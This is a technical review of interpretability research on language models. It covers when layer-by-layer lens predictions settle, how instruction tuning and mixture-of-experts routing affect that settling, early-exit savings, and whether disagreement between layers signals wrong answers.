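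Zhou measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's prediction and the same model's final one. In all six pairs, the tuned model stayed further from its final prediction until later in the stack. A sharper final distribution could by itself produce this gap, so Zhou matched tokens on that distribution's top probability, entropy and margin between the two leading tokens. In the late layers, the tuned models were still 0.43 nats further away with the logit lens and 0.76 nats further away with a tuned lens. Their top-1 token also changed about 0.2 more times in the remaining layers, a count that doesn't involve the final distribution. Because the gap appears with both kinds of lens, this is better evidence than any of the comparisons between generations.

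The size of the delay depends on the text and its format. When Zhou gave the base and tuned versions of four dense models the same text, written by the tuned version, the late gap was 1.18 nats if the tuned model received its usual chat formatting and 0.55 nats if it didn't. With text written by the base model, the gap was 0.61 nats. Matching the final distributions reduced that last gap to 0.03 nats (uncertainty range −0.18 to 0.23), though the matching was less exact than in the other tests. The delay may therefore appear mainly on the kind of text that tuned models write.

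Zhou then swapped feed-forward sublayers between the two versions of each dense model, in a window covering about 40% of the layers. The table shows the average change in divergence over the last fifth of the layers.

| Exchange | Early window | Middle window | Late window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned sublayers placed in the base model | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.34 |
| Base sublayers placed in the tuned model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

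Putting the tuned model's late feed-forward sublayers into the base model made it settle later, and the reverse swap made the tuned model settle earlier. Random changes of matched size had almost no effect (0.003 nats). In a rerun with different windows, the effect on the tuned model was still −0.63 nats, but the effect on the base model shrank to 0.07 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The late feed-forward sublayers clearly help sustain the delay in tuned models, but they may not be enough to create it in base models.

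### How many layers could a model skip?

To find how many layers a model could skip at most, Wei and colleagues ran an oracle test, in which the exit rule can use the final layer's output. For each new token, the model exits at the first layer whose logits have a cosine similarity of at least δ with the final logits. They then searched for the δ that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

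| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | MMLU layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | GSM8K layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | .74 → .69 | 7.26% | .61 → .57 | 4.48% |
| Llama2-7B | .41 → .38 | 4.69% | .21 → .17 | 2.13% |
| Qwen3-8B | .41 → .39 | 0.10% | .54 → .51 | 0.62% |
| Llama 4 Scout | .76 → .73 | 0.32% | .85 → .82 | 0.18% |
| Llama3-8B | .54 → .52 | 0.18% | .37 → .33 | 0.04% |
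| Qwen2-7B | .24 → .24 | 0.00% | .53 → .53 | 0.00% |

The largest saving, 7.26%, amounts to fewer than two of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers. The table lists the models in order of their adaptability scores, and the savings on GSM8K follow that order exactly. This is weaker evidence for the score than it seems, because the score and the exit rule both use logit similarity.

Wei and colleagues call these savings an upper bound, but other exit rules can save more. An oracle could instead exit at the first layer whose top-1 token equals the final one. The text would then be identical to the full model's, with no loss of accuracy at all. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks*, published the figures needed to estimate this saving for Qwen3-8B. They applied the logit lens at the answer position of 5,000 yes/no, multiple-choice and counting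 questions. The share of answers that already matched the final token was:

| After layer (of 36) | 23 | 27 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with final top-1 token | 0.2% | 4% | 13% | 32% | 63% | 61% | 78% |

On average, 2.9 intermediate layers per question predicted the same token as the final layer. Exiting at the first of these layers would therefore skip at least 2.9 layers on average, or 8% of the model. The similarity rule saved 0.1% and 0.6% in the same model, though on different questions and longer answers.

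These figures also show that Qwen3-8B's logit-lens predictions settle late. For 22% of the questions, the top-1 token changed at the last layer. The dip from 63% to 61% means that at least 2% of the questions had the final token at layer 33 and lost it at layer 34.

Trained exit rules skip even more layers. *SpecEE* (2025) uses small trained predictors to decide when to stop, and ran Llama2-7B for about 23 of its 32 layers on average without losing accuracy. In the oracle test, the same model could skip fewer than two layers. The low savings in that test therefore reflect its strict exit rule as well as unstable predictions.

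Some of the accuracy figures also look too low. Qwen2-7B scored .24 on MMLU, about what guessing among four options would give. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 70.3% for this model, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists 70.5% for its instruction-tuned version. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B scored .53, against listed scores of 80.2% and 85.7%. Llama3-8B also falls short of its listed scores, but by less on MMLU. Differences in prompting may explain some of this, but a score at chance suggests that the prompt or answer extraction failed for Qwen2-7B. If so, its row is weak evidence about early exit, and its adaptability score may also come from unusual text. With only 100 prompts per test, the five-point limit corresponds to five answers, so small differences between the other models aren't reliable either.

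Results differed less between tests than between models. For Qwen3-8B, similarity rose with depth in much the same way on all four tests, though values were somewhat lower on MMLU. The similarity of hidden states also varied little between inputs in almost every model.

### Dense, mixture-of-experts and state-space models

Wei and colleagues compared designs by plotting logit similarity across the layers of one model of each kind: Qwen3-8B (dense), Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) and Mamba-Codestral-7B (state-space). A state-space model replaces attention with a summary of the text that it updates at every token. Similarity rose most smoothly in the dense model and later in the mixture-of-experts model. The state-space model showed the least favourable pattern.

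The ranking of state-space models is uncertain. Mamba2-7B scores 0.48, above Llama3-8B, while Mamba1-130M has the lowest score on the list. Wei and colleagues attribute that low score to the model's small size, but the way it converts vectors to tokens could also explain it. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) notes that the Mamba models it tested use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a lens on their early layers, even a trained one, returns the input token. This lowers the similarity to the final output but isn't evidence that the model settles on its prediction late.

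The claim about mixture-of-experts models has a similar problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total parameters but uses only 3 billion per token, while Qwen3-8B uses all 8 billion. If scores rise with the computation spent on each token, the mixture-of-experts model should score lower for that reason alone. Wei and colleagues instead suggest that routing causes the final prediction to settle in deeper layers, but they did not test this by changing the routing.

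The paper's own scores are evidence for the opposite. They include 11 dense models that nobody had adapted for early exit. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, outscores nine of them, and gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, outscores all 11.

However, gpt-oss-20b's lead may not mean that its predictions settle early. An offset shared by all its logits could explain why the similarity between its intermediate and final logits is steadily high while the top-10 overlap fluctuates. In the six-layer example, the logits after layer 1, where "the" is the top prediction, have a similarity of −.95 with the final logits. Adding 10 to every logit at both layer 1 and the final layer changes no probability, but it raises the similarity to .97 and layer 1's contribution to the score from .14 to .91.

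The oracle test gives this explanation some support. Wei and colleagues had to set the similarity threshold at .96 on MMLU and .93 on GSM8K to keep gpt-oss-20b within five points of its full accuracy, and at those thresholds the model ran more than 92% of its layers. If high similarity from the early layers onward meant that the model had already reached its answer, it could have stopped much sooner.

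## What does expert routing do to intermediate predictions?

Expert routing lets a small difference in a model's internal state cause a large difference in the next update. This could plausibly make intermediate predictions less steady in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, and Wei and colleagues attributed the later settling of Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with the dense Qwen3-8B, to routing. In measurements on real models, such abrupt differences are common, but most barely change the final prediction. These measurements don't include how often the intermediate prediction changes from one layer to the next.

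### From router scores to an update

In an MoE layer, only the k experts with the highest router scores run. With x for the normalized residual-stream vector that enters the expert part of layer l, W_r for the router's matrix and S for the set of chosen experts, the scores, weights and update are:

s = W_r x

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_(j in S) exp(s_j)

h_l = h′_l + Σ_(i in S) g_i E_i(x)

A small change in x normally has a small effect on the scores, the weights and the experts' outputs. The choice of S is the exception, because an expert is either in the set or not.

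The two-number state used earlier can illustrate the effect of routing. Its numbers are the logits for "7" and "8", leaving out normalization. Suppose a layer has three experts and chooses two. Their router rows are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, −0.5) for C. To keep the arithmetic simple, their outputs are fixed at (0, 2) for A, (4, 0) for B and (0, 4) for C. The table shows how the layer handles two states that differ by only 0.02 in one number.

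| | State (3.00, 2.01) | State (3.00, 1.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Score of B | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| Score of C | 1.995 | 2.005 |
| Chosen experts | A and B | A and C |
| Weights | .73 and .27 | .73 and .27 |
| State after the layer | (4.08, 3.47) | (3.00, 4.53) |
| Top-1 token after the layer | 7 | 8 |

Both states favour "7" before the layer. Afterwards, one still does and the other has flipped to "8". At an exact tie between expert i, which is in the set, and expert j, which is just outside it, the size of the jump is:

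jump = g_i (E_j(x) − E_i(x))

The jump is large if the two experts produce very different outputs, but the weight they receive limits its size. A tie at the boundary always involves the chosen expert with the lowest weight, which is at most one half when two experts are chosen and at most one eighth when eight are, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that almost all of the input space close to such ties is near a tie between just two experts. The space near ties among three or more is negligible by comparison. They also proved that a state drifting at random will eventually reach a tie, and that the first tie it reaches will be between two experts.

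### Does a near-tie make a trajectory less stable?

Most small changes to a token's state don't switch its experts. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) notes that the same error in a state can change the experts for a token near the routing boundary but not for one far from it. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that tokens with similar states received similar router scores in five pretrained models, as expected when the scores come from a matrix multiplication.

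The near-tie argument also has a gap, because it relies on comparing two almost identical states at the same layer, whereas a trajectory is the path of one state through many layers. In a single run, each layer's router chooses once, from that layer's own experts. A dense model also uses different weights at every layer, so a change of weights between layers is not unique to models with routing. Routing would cause more flips only if the experts' updates were larger than those of a dense feed-forward sublayer, or less consistent from one layer to the next.

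Repeated routing steadied intermediate predictions in one small model. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a model that chooses experts three times within each layer, updating the state after each choice. Under the logit lens, the average probability of the correct next token rose at every step in every layer. Successive updates also pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). However, the model had only 36 million parameters and unusually simple experts. An average can also rise steadily while predictions for individual tokens flip.

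### Near-ties in Qwen3-30B-A3B

Experts' router scores are often so close that rounding errors change which experts are chosen. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, 2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B write solutions to 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through the model in a second program that rounds differently. About 10% of router decisions changed, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. The average token had changes in about six of the model's 48 layers, though switches in earlier layers may have caused some of the later ones.

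They estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' final predictions, then repeated the test with the second program forced to use the experts the first had chosen.

| Model | Divergence between programs (nats) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.00064 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.00154 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same experts forced | 0.00075 |

Forcing the experts removed almost 90% of the difference between the two models, which is good evidence that routing makes the MoE model more sensitive to tiny disturbances. The effect is very small on average but uneven across tokens. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

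Wang (2026), in *Admissible Perturbations in Piecewise-Smooth Computation*, traced two expert switches in the base version of the same model after making very slight changes to its weights. In one case, the scores of two experts in layer 33 were two rounding steps apart. When they were exchanged, the divergence from the original model's prediction rose from about 10⁻¹² to 0.0003 nats. In the other, two experts in layer 25 were exactly tied. Switching them changed which experts were chosen at twelve later points, including some at later tokens, and restoring the original expert undid all twelve changes.

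The most probable token stayed the same in both cases, so a cascade of a dozen switches can leave the last layer's top prediction unchanged. The cascade could still have changed the top prediction at intermediate layers, which Wang did not read. Wang found these switches because they exceeded a strict divergence limit of 0.00002 nats, so a typical switch probably has even less effect.

### Where the choice of experts matters

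The choice of experts matters much more when the model is unsure of the next token. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts in the last layer with 32 alternative sets of eight, drawn at random from the 32 highest-scoring experts, and compared the probabilities the model gave to the token that actually came next.

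| Average probability with alternative experts | Share of tokens | Probability with the model's own choice | Probability with the best of all 33 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly mattered for almost four fifths of tokens, but for the least certain 7%, the best set raised the probability by 20 percentage points. That figure overstates the effect of a typical switch, because it comes from the best of 33 results and the alternative sets can differ in several experts at once. The set the model actually used did about as well as the average alternative.

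Changing the experts in an earlier layer also affected the final prediction. For the least certain tokens, the gap was 11 points in the first layer and 13 in a middle one. In the last layers of three other MoE models, the gap ranged from 12 points in gpt-oss-20b to 25 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

If routing adds flips, they should be concentrated on the small share of tokens where the model is uncertain. A dense model would also be most likely to flip on these tokens, because its leading candidates are close together and a small change can reorder them. A comparison of the two designs would therefore need to match tokens by how confident each model is.

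### One expert or six

In *MoE Lens* (2025), Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues used the logit lens to ask how much each chosen expert contributes. They studied DeepSeekMoE, which picks six of 64 experts in each layer and also has two shared experts that process every token. At each layer, they added either the output of the highest-weighted expert or the weighted outputs of all six to the residual stream, and then decoded the result:

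one expert: softmax(W_U · Norm(h′_l + g_1 E_1(x)))

six experts: softmax(W_U · Norm(h′_l + g_1 E_1(x) + … + g_6 E_6(x)))

The two readings gave nearly the same distribution over next tokens. The cosine similarity of the two states reached 0.95 in some layers, and using only the top expert raised the model's perplexity by about 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.05 nats per token. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the other five experts contribute very little.

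The cosine similarity is weak evidence for this because both states contain the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and two updates of length 2.3 are perpendicular to it and to each other. The updates have nothing in common, but adding each one separately to the stream gives two states with a similarity of 100 / (100 + 2.3²) = 0.95. A high similarity can mean that the experts agree, or only that a single layer's update is small compared with the residual stream.

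The perplexity figure is more convincing because it measures predictions directly. If dropping five of the six experts raises perplexity so little, exchanging only the lowest-weighted one should usually raise it even less. But an average increase in loss of 0.05 nats could come from a slight change at every token or from an increase of 1 nat at one token in twenty. Yoon and colleagues' results suggest that the increase is uneven. Their largest gap for uncertain tokens was in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which also has 64 routed experts, six of them chosen for each token, and two shared experts.

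DeepSeekMoE's shared experts may also make it less dependent on its routed experts. gpt-oss-20b has no shared experts, so the result may not apply to it.

### Links between layers

A switch in one layer could have a larger effect if it influenced the routers in later layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, measured these links in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. The router reads the residual stream, which is a sum, so they could split each expert's score into contributions from the token embedding and from every earlier sublayer. With r_n for the router row of expert n, c for one earlier component's output, and the normalization fixed at its value for the full state:

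s_n = Σ_c r_n · Norm(c)

A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score doesn't affect which experts the router picks. Li and colleagues therefore measured a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts. Except in the first few layers, earlier MoE layers usually had more influence than attention sublayers.

Most components had less influence on more distant layers, but a few kept their influence through much of the model's depth. In OLMoE, which has 16 layers, MoE layers 1 and 4 (counting from zero) did so, mainly because of one expert in each. When the researchers set the layer-1 expert's output to zero, the long-range influence of both layers disappeared. They conclude that the layer-1 expert activates the layer-4 expert, and that the two together steer routing from layer 5 onward.

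This correlated firing means that the updates of different MoE layers aren't independent, but it could make predictions either more or less stable. If linked experts shift the prediction in the same direction, it should be more stable across layers. If an early change in routing leads later layers to use experts that promote another token, it should be less stable. Li and colleagues did not decode the states into tokens, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

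They replaced the lowest-ranked chosen expert in OLMoE with one the router had not chosen. The pattern of influence on later routers changed little, even when the replacement was the lowest-ranked expert of all. Long-range links therefore seem to depend on a few dominant experts rather than on experts close to a tie. The cascade of twelve switches that Wang traced may be an unusual case.

### Two MoE models under the same lenses

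Lens readings of two MoE models can differ greatly. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (November 2026), Dimofte, Bau and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B navigate small grid mazes. At each layer, they measured how much probability a lens gave to a list of several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left", and to a second list related to the grid. The table gives the layer with the highest value, counting from zero.

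| Model | Layers | Peak with logit lens | Peak with Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 13 for both lists | 15 for direction, 14 for the grid |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | no clear peak; flat from layer 0 to 33 | 27 for both lists |

With the logit lens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B shows almost no pattern until the last few layers, while the other model has a peak just past the middle. With the Jacobian lens, both models show a broad band of high values in the middle layers, with a peak for direction about two thirds of the way through. Much of the apparent difference between the models therefore comes from how well the logit lens fits each one, and the flat profile is not evidence of the depth at which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B processes directions.

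These profiles measure the presence of a topic rather than the stability of a prediction, so they can't show that one model's predictions flip more than the other's. But the two models differ widely under the logit lens even though both use routing, so comparing one dense model with one MoE model isn't enough to reveal the effect of routing.

The same experiments show that a lens can miss a decision that the state already contains. Dimofte and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict, from the state at a token, which move gpt-oss-20b would make if its reasoning stopped there. A linear classifier at layer 15 was right 80% of the time at the tokens where direction words scored highest. The move that the Jacobian lens ranked highest was right only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing among four moves. Flips between moves in those lens readings would be weak evidence about whether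 the model's choice was changing.

### What a fair comparison needs

To isolate the effect of routing, a comparison of dense and MoE models should meet four conditions:

- **Training.** The models should learn from the same text, for the same number of tokens, with the same instruction tuning or none. Instruction tuning alone can delay agreement with the final layer.
- **Size.** One dense model can't match both the active and the total parameters of an MoE model, so the comparison needs two. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) follows this approach, pairing each MoE model with dense models of similar active and total size, from the same family where possible.
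- **Depth.** The models should have the same number of layers, so that flip counts and stabilization depths are directly comparable.
- **Lens.** Each model needs its own trained lens. A Jacobian lens has a particular weakness here. Its derivatives describe small changes with the chosen experts held fixed, so they miss the jump when an expert switches.

The comparison of Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-30B-A3B fails at least three of these conditions. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48, Qwen3-8B is dense and uses more than twice as many parameters per token, and Wei and colleagues did not use a trained lens.

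Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) come closer to a matched comparison in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a dense and an MoE model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories. The models meet the conditions on training and depth, and they meet the size condition if only active parameters are counted. But they were compared only at the third layer, with a crosscoder, a network used to find features shared by two models' states. It found 3,226 features specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the MoE model, but these counts don't measure how predictions change with depth. Five layers would also allow few flips.

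*Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) includes deeper models, with dense, standard MoE and wide-expert versions that all have 19 layers. The standard MoE model reached a lower loss than the other two. This difference would complicate a study of stability, because a model that predicts better may also have fewer cases where the top tokens have similar probabilities. Matching tokens on the final distribution, as Zhou did for base and tuned models, would reduce the problem.

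Among larger models, OLMoE-1B-7B is a natural candidate for comparison with dense models. It has 16 layers and 7 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active, and its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, also publishes the dense OLMo models. OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters would match its active and total size, respectively. The models may still differ in training text, training length or number of layers, so a study would have to check each of these before attributing a difference to routing.

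An experiment within one MoE model would not require a matched pair. Tran Huu and colleagues developed a way to smooth the routing of existing models by blending in experts that score just below the cutoff, so the output changes gradually instead of jumping. Researchers could count flips on the same text with and without this smoothing, using lenses trained the same way for both versions. If smoothing reduced flips without changing the final predictions much, abrupt switching would be a likely cause of the flips that disappeared.

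## Does disagreement between layers signal a wrong answer?

Wrong short answers tend to stabilize slightly later than right ones, but the difference is too small to identify which answers are wrong. In a direct comparison on two models, the final layer's confidence predicted errors better than the depth at which the answer stabilized. Detectors that read many layers can outperform the final layer alone, but it isn't clear that they do so by detecting disagreement between layers.

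Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, such as a letter, a name, or "yes" or "no". Whether such an answer is right depends largely on a single token, usually the first, so researchers can check how the predictions for that token across layers relate to whether the answer is right.

### How much later do wrong answers stabilize?

Kim and colleagues used tuned lenses to measure stabilization depth on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, some in several versions. They tested five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each of the 85 combinations of model and dataset version, they correlated stabilization depth with whether the answer was wrong.

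The correlation was positive in 81 of the 85 cases, so wrong answers tended to stabilize later in almost every case. But it averaged only 0.23 and was below 0.3 in 58 cases. The paper's text gives the shares as 97% positive and 80% below 0.3, but its table gives 95% and 68%. Three of the four negative correlations came from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

A correlation of 0.3 means that stabilization depth accounts for 9% of the variation in whether answers are wrong. If half the answers are wrong and the depths of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the average wrong answer stabilizes 0.63 standard deviations later than the average right one. Under these assumptions, a randomly chosen wrong answer stabilizes later than a randomly chosen right one 67% of the time. A rule that flags the half of answers that stabilize later as wrong would be correct 62% of the time,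 compared with 50% for random guessing. At the average correlation of 0.23, these figures fall to 63% and 59%.

The first of these percentages is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that is no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

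Kim and colleagues also averaged the probability of the model's final choice at each layer. This average jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, but afterward it stayed lower for wrong answers.

In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the delay for wrong answers was longer on datasets where the model performed better. Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may learn to adapt their processing to uncertainty. Lucky guesses could also produce this pattern, because when a model scores close to chance on a dataset, most of its right answers are guesses, and there is no reason for right guesses to stabilize earlier than wrong ones. The two largest models showed no significant trend, which also gives little support to the idea that the delay grows with capability.

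### Instruction tuning changes confidence more than timing

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make with high confidence. They put 22,267 factual questions to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to their instruction-tuned versions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities was at least 95%.

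Tuning made confident errors far more common. In the main comparison, they rose from 97 to 1,366 for Mistral-7B and from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. The exact size of the Qwen3-8B increase is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 92 and 924 for the same pair of models, a tenfold rise instead of a 35-fold one. The larger Qwen3-14B was no safer, with confident errors rising from 104 to 2,061. That was 9.3% of its answers after tuning, compared with 7.9% for the tuned Qwen3-8B.

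To find out when these answers formed, Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the first answer token in two model pairs. They included only answers that passed the 95% threshold. Most groups contained 500 answers, but the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B made only 97 and 50 confident errors, respectively. The table gives the average stabilization depth.

| Model | Layers | Base, right answers | Base, wrong answers | Tuned, right answers | Tuned, wrong answers |
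|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.19 | 27.94 | 27.26 | 28.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 31.59 | 32.12 | 35.35 | 35.34 |

In Mistral-7B, wrong answers stabilized about one layer later than right ones, both before and after tuning. Tuning moved the average stabilization layer by less than half a layer, even though it multiplied the number of confident errors by 14. In Qwen3-8B, tuning delayed stabilization by more than three layers, consistent with the delay Zhou found in other tuned models. But the delay affected both right and wrong answers, and the half-layer gap between them disappeared.

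The effect of tuning on confidence is easier to see in a series of public checkpoints that starts from an earlier version of Mistral-7B. The average entropy at the first answer token fell from 3.15 nats in the base model to 0.70 after two stages of tuning. These values are equivalent to uniform distributions over about 23 tokens and two tokens, respectively.

Because every answer in the layer comparison was already confident, it is a useful test of whether stabilization depth adds anything to the final probability. Huang and colleagues calculated how well several signals separated the tuned models' 500 confident wrong answers from their 500 confident right ones:

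| Signal | AUROC, Mistral-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the final distribution | 0.686 | 0.732 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Growth of the top token's lead from middle to late layers | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Stabilization depth | 0.608 | 0.499 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.535 | 0.516 |

Stabilization depth predicted wrong answers less well than final entropy in both models, and no better than chance in Qwen3-8B. Even final entropy, the best signal, had limited practical value. When Huang and colleagues discarded the 20% of confident answers with the highest final entropy, accuracy among the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% in Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% in Qwen3-8B.

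The chance-level result for Qwen3-8B may be partly due to the lens. The average depth was 35.3 out of 36, and nearly every answer stabilized in the last two layers, which leaves almost no variation for a detector to use. With a trained lens, the final token might appear at earlier layers, and a difference between right and wrong answers might show up. Huang and colleagues didn't use a trained lens or test whether depth and entropy together work better than entropy alone.

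They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of several versions of Mistral-7B to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. At layer 16, the halfway point, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that a model's internal states give no early warning of a confident error. A hidden state can therefore contain evidence that an answer is wrong long before the logit lens shows which answer the model will give.

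### Do detectors that read every layer do better?

A detector can combine a layer-by-layer record of the prediction into one error score, instead of using only the depth at which the top token stabilizes. The strongest evidence that earlier layers add useful information comes from Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*. For every layer, they recorded the entropy of the lens prediction, the probability and rank of the token the model went on to write, and whether that token was among the most likely candidates. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the answer was right.

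Liu and colleagues tested six dense models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions). Logit-lens features from all layers gave an AUROC of 0.75–0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71–0.94 on MMLU. Asking the models afterwards how confident they were in their answers gave 0.51–0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.50–0.63 on MMLU. Liu and colleagues also tried a tuned lens on three of the models, and its features gave nearly the same results as the logit lens.

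They also trained one classifier on the final layer alone and another on all the other layers. The second classifier had the higher AUROC in all six models on both datasets. This is evidence that earlier layers contain information about correctness that the final confidence lacks.

The comparison is uneven, however. If a model always writes its top token, that token always ranks first at the final layer and is always among the most likely candidates, so these two features never vary. That leaves the final-layer classifier with only entropy and one probability, while the other classifier has several useful features from each of dozens of layers. Many of those features come from layers just before the last, where the prediction is already close to final, so the gain may come from measuring confidence repeatedly. When Liu and colleagues ranked individual features by importance on TriviaQA, the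 final layer's entropy and probability came first in every model.

Liu and colleagues also measured more directly how much predictions change. In each layer, they applied the logit lens before and after the feed-forward sublayer and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions. A random forest classifier using only these divergences predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72–0.77 on TriviaQA, but 0.54–0.56, barely above chance, in the five models tested on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The TriviaQA result doesn't show that larger changes mean more errors, because the classifier could link errors to larger or smaller changes at any layer.

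A higher AUROC than final-layer confidence can also result from giving the detector the answer. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, a master's project at the University at Buffalo, applied the logit lens to Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 on 2,500 short texts. LayerLens combines three features of a token's path through the layers:

- the share of steps at which its rank improves;
- how early it enters the top 100;
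- the share of layers at which it is in the top ten.

On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, this score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final softmax probability.

LayerLens follows the token that actually comes next in the text. If the model is about to write "7" and the text has "8", the score depends on the rank of "8". Software checking whether "7" is wrong wouldn't have the "8". Rathi also fitted the weights of the three features on the full set of texts, leaving no separate data to test the score. When the final probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, where a second signal would be most useful, softmax scored 0.837 and LayerLens 0.601. The project therefore doesn't show that a trajectory improves on final confidence in practice.

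Its most striking figure, an 86.1% error rate among tokens that rose sharply only in the last quarter of the layers, has a similar weakness. That rate counts synonyms and similar words as right. Rathi describes this as a failure that cannot be detected from the final layer, but these tokens had an average final probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for tokens that rose early, so final-layer probability does separate the two groups on average. Errors were also common among the tokens that rose early, where the original word ranked first at some layer only 47% of the time.

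Two papers from a Japanese language-processing conference in March 2026 compare their detectors with classifiers of hidden states, not with final confidence. In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga gave six Llama and Qwen models 6,084 statements and asked whether each statement was true. At each layer, they recorded the average logit for each of six groups of tokens, which were the variants of "true", "yes", "correct", "false", "no" and "incorrect". A small neural network used these values to classify the statement. They always tested the network on a subject area that was not in its training data.

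| Model | Accuracy of the model's own answer | Accuracy using logits from many layers | Accuracy using the hidden state at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.8% |

A classifier using the logits did nearly as well as one using the full hidden state, with at most 192 numbers instead of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also outperformed the model's own answers, most of all for the one-billion-parameter model. But this gain may not come from the trajectory. Lee and Yoshinaga found that the models lean towards "true", and that "true" tends to rise earlier than "false" whichever is correct. A classifier could correct this bias using only the final layer, by requiring a larger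 lead for "true". The table doesn't include such a classifier, so it can't separate the benefit of the trajectory from that of an adjusted threshold.

They also plotted average ranks by layer for Llama-3.2-3B. When the model was wrong, the gap between the "true" and "false" groups was narrower, and the rank of the rejected group varied more from one statement to another. This fits the idea that wrong answers involve closer competition between candidates. But variation between statements doesn't show that the prediction flips between layers for a single statement, and a narrow gap at the last layer would already appear as low confidence.

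The other conference paper is the only one of these detector studies to cover mixture-of-experts models. Inoue (2026), in *P2LD*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b answer 5,000 questions each from the HaluEval dataset, and used GPT-5.2 to label the answers as right or wrong. The detector averages the hidden state over the answer's tokens and takes the change from each layer to the next. It reduces each change to a single number and combines these numbers into an error score:

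Δ_l = h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l

With 4,000 training answers, the AUROC was 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.922 for gpt-oss-20b. A neural network given the hidden state from a single layer reached 0.927 and 0.903, but it had a slightly higher area under the precision–recall curve in both models, so Inoue considers the two methods about equal.

The advantage of using all layers was clearer with little training data. With four labelled answers, the all-layer method's average AUROC in Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for the single-layer network. This is probably because the best single layer is hard to identify from a few examples. Even with 100 examples, the choice of layer varied widely between samples.

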